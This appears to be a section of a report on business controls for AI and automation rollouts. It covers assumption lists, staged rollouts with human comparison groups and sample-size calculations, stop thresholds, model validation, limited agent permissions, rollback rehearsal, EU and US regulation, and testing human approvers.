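The controls below limit the damage a mistake can do before the firm finds it, as the limited size of the McDonald's trial did. Most are old ideas from planning, statistics and engineering, and several work even if nobody has guessed which assumption will fail.

### A written list of assumptions

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, but a firm can use a much smaller version. For each load-bearing assumption, it writes down a warning sign (a "signpost", as Dewar calls it), a person who watches for the sign, and what that person will do. Here is such a list for an imaginary firm that wants an AI assistant to answer refund questions so that it can cut 20 support jobs:

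| Assumption | Warning sign | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant resolves refund questions as well as staff do | Its resolution rate is 3 points below theirs | Head of support | Send refund questions back to staff |
| Other demand stays level | Calls reaching staff rise by 2% | Workforce planner | Postpone the job cuts |
| The refund policy pages are current | Nobody has reviewed a page for six months | Policy manager | Remove the page from the assistant's sources |
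| Staff could take the work back | Fewer than five people handled refunds this quarter | Head of support | Add refund shifts |

Writing the expected saving as a formula can reveal an assumption that nobody noticed making. The firm might multiply the calls removed each week by the minutes per call, then divide by the minutes an employee spends on calls each week. The formula has no term for the remaining calls, so the firm is assuming that they stay the same. Commonwealth Bank's job cuts may have depended on a similar assumption.

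The list takes a few people a day or two to write and then needs regular checks. There is little evidence on how well it works, because nobody seems to have compared firms that keep such lists with firms that don't. The list can also become a formality, like Knight's compliance reviews.

### Staged rollout and a human comparison group

A staged rollout might take a system from 1% of cases to 10% and then to all of them. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day at full scale and errors take 40 days to surface, it will have made 400,000 decisions by the time the firm sees the first errors from a full launch, compared with 4,000 from a launch at 1%.

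Each stage of a rollout has to last longer than errors take to appear. If they take 40 days, a two-week stage mainly shows that the software runs. Each stage also has to include the conditions that the assumption is about, which neither Knight's staged installation nor Zillow's city-by-city expansion did.

A firm can test an AI assistant by sending a random share of cases to people instead and comparing the results. Both groups get the same mix of questions in the same weeks, so any difference beyond chance comes from who handled them. A comparison with last year's results can mislead because customers, products and seasons change too. The firm should count each conversation in the group where it started. Otherwise, the hard questions that the assistant passes to staff will lower the staff's results and raise the assistant's.

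Random comparison has the best evidence behind it of all these methods, because it is how researchers test drugs and many other things.

### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose staff resolve 90% of queries and the firm wants to know whether its assistant resolves only 87%. The measured rates will differ a little by chance, so the firm needs enough conversations to tell whether the difference is real.

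By convention, it might test at the 5% level with 80% power. At the 5% level, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the assistant and the staff are equally good. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point fall if the fall is real. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The resolution rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.90 and 0.87, so the terms in square brackets, which measure how much single results vary, are 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031. The squared difference between the rates is 0.0009. Multiplying 0.2031 by about 7.85 and dividing by 0.0009 gives about 1,770.

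With 1,770 conversations in each group, chance typically moves the measured difference by about 1.1 percentage points. The threshold for reporting a difference is 2.1 points, and a true difference of 3 points will produce a measured difference above that about four times in five.

Klarna's assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or 1,770 every 33 minutes. A human group of 1,770 conversations would be less than 0.1% of that month's volume. It would be better to spread the sample over several weeks to include nights and weekends. At 11 minutes each, the conversations would take staff about 325 hours. At $30 an hour, that would cost less than $10,000, under a tenth of what Klarna expected the assistant to save in a day.

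Smaller differences need much larger samples. The last column is for a firm that has 200 conversations a day and splits them evenly.

| Resolution rate falls from 90% to | Conversations in each group | Time needed at the small firm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 2 days |
| 87% | 1,770 | 18 days |
| 89% | 14,750 | 5 months |
| 89.5% | 57,800 | 19 months |

A large service can therefore detect even a slight fall almost at once. A small firm can detect only a large fall that quickly, but it has fewer customers who could be harmed before it notices a smaller one.

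### What the test can miss

An overall rate can hide a serious fault in one type of question. If 5% of conversations are about refunds and the resolution rate for those falls from 90% to 60%, the overall rate falls only to 88.5%, and the test would probably miss it. But each group of 1,770 contains about 88 refund conversations, and around 30 are enough to detect a fall that large. The firm should check each type of question separately and repeat the test for any type that looks bad, because checking 20 types at the 5% level produces an average of one false alarm even when nothing is wrong.

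The test is also reliable only if "resolved" is defined well. If customers notice wrong answers only after 40 days, as some of Klarna's might, the firm needs to count the resolved cases again at that point.

Customer loss takes even longer to measure. Suppose 10% of customers normally leave each year and poor service raises this to 11%. Detecting the change requires about 14,750 customers in each group, the same number as for a fall from 90% to 89%. A large firm can easily find that many, but it has to keep them in the same group for a year. Few managers will wait a year before expanding the automation, so they have to base that decision on the early measures and keep the comparison running afterwards.

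Lost skill among staff can make the assistant look better. If the staff in the comparison group get less practice and their rate slips from 90% to 87%, an assistant at 87% appears to match them, although both are worse than the staff originally were. Keeping the original 90% as a second benchmark solves this problem. The test still can't show whether the remaining staff could handle the full workload, so the firm has to check that separately.

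### Stop thresholds

A firm should decide before launch how bad results must be for it to stop the automation, because afterwards the savings are in the budget and managers have a reason to explain bad results away.

How fast a firm is losing money determines whether a person or software should stop the loss. Suppose a firm is willing to lose $100,000. The small insurer at the start of this report lost $1,000 a day, so it would reach that limit in 100 days, and a monthly meeting would be fast enough. A firm losing money as fast as Knight did would reach it in less than a second. Only software can react in that time, which is why the Market Access Rule requires automatic limits.

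A tight threshold causes false alarms. If a firm runs the 1,770-conversation test every month on an assistant that is as good as its staff, each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that the assistant is worse. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Stopping only after two bad months in a row cuts this to below 1%, but it also lowers the chance of catching, within two months, a real 3-point fall, from 96% to 64%. At Klarna's first-month volume, a fall of that size would leave 69,000 more queries unresolved each month. As a compromise, the firm could stop expanding after one bad month and withdraw the assistant after two in a row.

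False alarms do less harm if the firm has people ready to take over from the AI. A firm without them will be tempted to set the alarm threshold so loosely that the alarm never goes off.

### Independent validation

When a system relies on a statistical model, such as one that forecasts prices, someone who didn't build the model can check it before first use and periodically afterwards. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this "effective challenge". The challengers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. They examine the model's reasoning, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change.

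Several points in the guidance fit Zillow closely, although Zillow was not a bank. The guidance suggests further analysis before a firm extends a model beyond its original purpose, as Zillow did when it turned an estimate of a house's current value into an opening offer. It treats overlays as a legitimate response to a model that no longer performs well, so using one isn't in itself a sign of misconduct. But it recommends measuring how good expert judgement has been when a model's design depends heavily on it. If an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validating it, the bank can limit the model's use until then.

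Validation requires paying a few specialists and adds some delay before launch. Its main weakness is that the guidance doesn't count simple spreadsheet arithmetic as a model, so validators could approve an AI system without ever seeing the staffing calculation based on it. The regulators drew on 15 years of supervision and industry comments, which is useful experience but doesn't measure how many losses validation prevented.

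### Limited permissions and rehearsed rollback

An agent that works through an employee's account can do whatever that employee can, as Kiro reportedly could at AWS. A firm can instead give the agent its own account, with only the permissions its task needs. An agent that handles billing complaints could be allowed to read customer records and issue refunds of up to $100, but not to delete anything.

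A cap on the number of actions also helps. If the agent normally issues 40 refunds an hour, each for at most $100, a cap of 80 an hour keeps the total to $8,000 in the worst hour. Without the cap, a fault that issued a $50 refund every second would cost $180,000 in an hour. These limits reduce losses even before anybody notices the fault. But engineers have to maintain the settings, and the agent sometimes has to leave a legitimate job for a person to finish.

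Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a system. To rehearse it, engineers restore the old version on a test system, send it realistic work and time the restoration. Knight's staff tried a rollback during the emergency and spread the fault to seven more servers. A rehearsal that included the new kind of order could have revealed this problem in advance. Wharton also recommends simulating failures before deployment to find out how far the damage would spread. If four engineers each spend one day a quarter on rehearsals, the rehearsals will take 16 working days a year.

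Rollback restores software, but it can't return a house to its seller or bring back an employee who has taken another job.

### Keeping people until the results are in

The simplest way to keep fallback capacity is to delay job cuts until the comparison has run for long enough. If ten people earn $60,000 a year each, keeping them for three more months costs $150,000. If the firm lets them go and the automation fails, the firm pays $300,000 to hire and train replacements and perhaps loses another $300,000 to disruption while short-staffed. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of needing them back is above 25%.

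That is a fairly high chance, so keeping ten people idle is often a waste. But if they spend the three months on other work worth two-thirds of their pay, the net cost falls to $50,000, and keeping them is worthwhile when the chance is above about 8%. A firm with many vacancies, like Commonwealth Bank, can do this more easily than one that is shrinking everywhere.

The human comparison group keeps some people in practice, but far too few to take the work back from the AI. The 325 hours in the Klarna example would occupy two or three employees for a month, while the assistant was supposedly doing the work of 700. A firm that wants to keep that option needs a much larger group than the statistical comparison requires, or a supplier that has agreed to provide people at short notice.

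### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed duties on oversight and stopping, but they don't apply yet. They concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and halt them safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of firms that use them. These firms must:

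- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it without undue delay if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace

The duties were originally set to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Private firms that put a system into service before the relevant date have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that starts using a credit-scoring system in November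 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their best-known guidance on models, which dated from 2011, with the revised guidance on validation. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because both are changing so fast. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of these technologies.

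In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the US government's new name for AI, "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than the technology's sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors a bank may consider, and says that banks may test how they would detect, contain, suspend and recover from a faulty system. The framework creates no enforceable requirements.

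State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework for use in any industry. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations decide who can override or switch off an AI system that isn't performing as intended. The framework is voluntary, so a firm can ignore this advice unless a contract or another rule requires it.

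### Automation that the rules leave out

The rules cover only a small part of corporate automation. In the EU, the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and essential services. Statewatch's *Annex I* includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection.

| Type of automation | EU high-risk duties, once they start | US model-risk guidance |
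|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | At banks, unless the AI is generative or agentic |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | At banks, unless the AI is generative or agentic |
| Forecasting house prices for a buyer | Generally no | Only at banks |
| Customer service by a generative AI assistant | Generally no | No |
| AI agents that change software | Generally no | No |
| Checking cars for cosmetic defects | No | No |

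Some systems are harder to classify. Software that chooses which employees to dismiss would be high-risk under the EU's employment category, but software that forecasts how many employees a call centre needs probably would not be. A camera on a production line may count as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent injuries. The new EU regulation excludes systems intended only for automation, service efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give examples to help firms with such cases.

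Even where Article 14 applies, it is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a firm could comply fully and still lose $500 million on badly priced houses. A few industries, such as stockbroking, have more specific rules that protect shareholders' money. Most other firms have to adopt these controls out of self-interest.

### Do the warnings look clear only in hindsight?

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who don't know do. They also overestimate how well they would have predicted it. People reading about corporate failures can make the same error. Knight's 97 emails look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what happened next with Power Peg, but Knight's staff may have been used to harmless automatic messages.

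A control can be useful even if no one can tell in advance which warning will matter. Suppose monitoring raises 200 alarms a year, only one of them is serious, and each takes two hours to check at $100 an hour. Checking them all costs $40,000 a year, which is worthwhile if catching the serious fault early saves more than that. The firm can estimate both amounts beforehand. It can also apply a proposed threshold to its past data and count how often the threshold would have stopped a system that was working well.

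Some of the warnings in these cases came from people who didn't yet know the outcome. A month before Zillow closed its house-buying business, analysts said it was overpaying, and Commonwealth Bank's staff disputed the bank's figures before it withdrew the job cuts. The objection about hindsight applies more strongly to Ford, where nobody seems to have had a number that would have shown the loss of experience at the time.

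### The cost of delay

Controls can be expensive if the automation works. Suppose a firm expects to save $1 million a month. A three-month pilot on a tenth of the work gives up $2.7 million in savings. If the automation fails, a full launch would lose $20 million and the pilot only $2 million. The pilot is therefore worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 15% ($2.7 million divided by the $18 million difference). If waiting would also let a competitor take customers worth $5 million, the break-even chance rises to 43%, and a firm that is fairly confident in the automation should probably launch at once.

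Good measurement lowers the cost of a pilot. If a comparison group gives the answer in one month, the pilot forgoes only $900,000, and the break-even chance falls to 5% in the case without the competitor. A pilot is also worth less to a firm that can back out cheaply, so managers who want to move fast have good reason to keep the old process running for a while.

Firms also tend to overestimate what they give up by waiting. Bain & Company surveyed 951 companies for a 2026 brief on automation. While 37% had aimed for cost reductions of 11% to 20%, nearly 40% of those that measured their results had achieved 10% or less. If the firm in the example saves only half of what it expects, it also forgoes only half as much in savings while it runs the pilot. Zillow may have similarly overestimated the value of catching up with Opendoor.

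One Bain finding gives the objection some support. Among companies that met their savings targets, 50% let agents act on their own, at least within guardrails, compared with 38% of those that missed them. Greater autonomy may have produced the savings, but companies may also have given more autonomy to agents that were already doing well.

### Approvers who approve everything

The objection to human approval is largely correct, as Green's survey of oversight policies and the warning from Amazon's top security engineer suggest. The AI Act tries to address this by requiring systems to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for this bias unevenly between developers and the firms that use their systems. Awareness is also a weak remedy,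 because a reviewer who knows about the bias may still have too many cases to examine each one carefully.

Asking for fewer approvals helps. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours. If only 31 of those actions change anything, as with the agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro team, checking only those takes about an hour and a half.

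A firm can also test whether its approvers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which says overseers should be able to interpret outputs correctly and override them when necessary. One practical method comes from airports, where software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A firm could similarly add 50 cases with known errors to the approval queue each month and block them from taking effect.

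If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch between 70% and 90% of similar errors. If 2% of real cases are wrong, catching 80% of them reduces the error rate to 0.4%. If reviewers catch only 10 of the 50, the rate falls only to 1.6%, and the firm is paying for a check that misses most errors. It should then give each reviewer fewer cases or have software block the most damaging actions.

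Many firms rely on human approval but may not have tested it. In Bain's survey, 38% of companies said their agents require human approval, 32% said their agents act within guardrails and bring in a person for exceptions, and 7% said they run fully autonomous agents. These figures don't measure how often approvers refuse an action. Bain also found that IT departments, business units and central teams share responsibility for governance almost evenly, with no clear owner in most organisations. An approver at such a company who spots a dangerous pattern may not know who can stop the agent.
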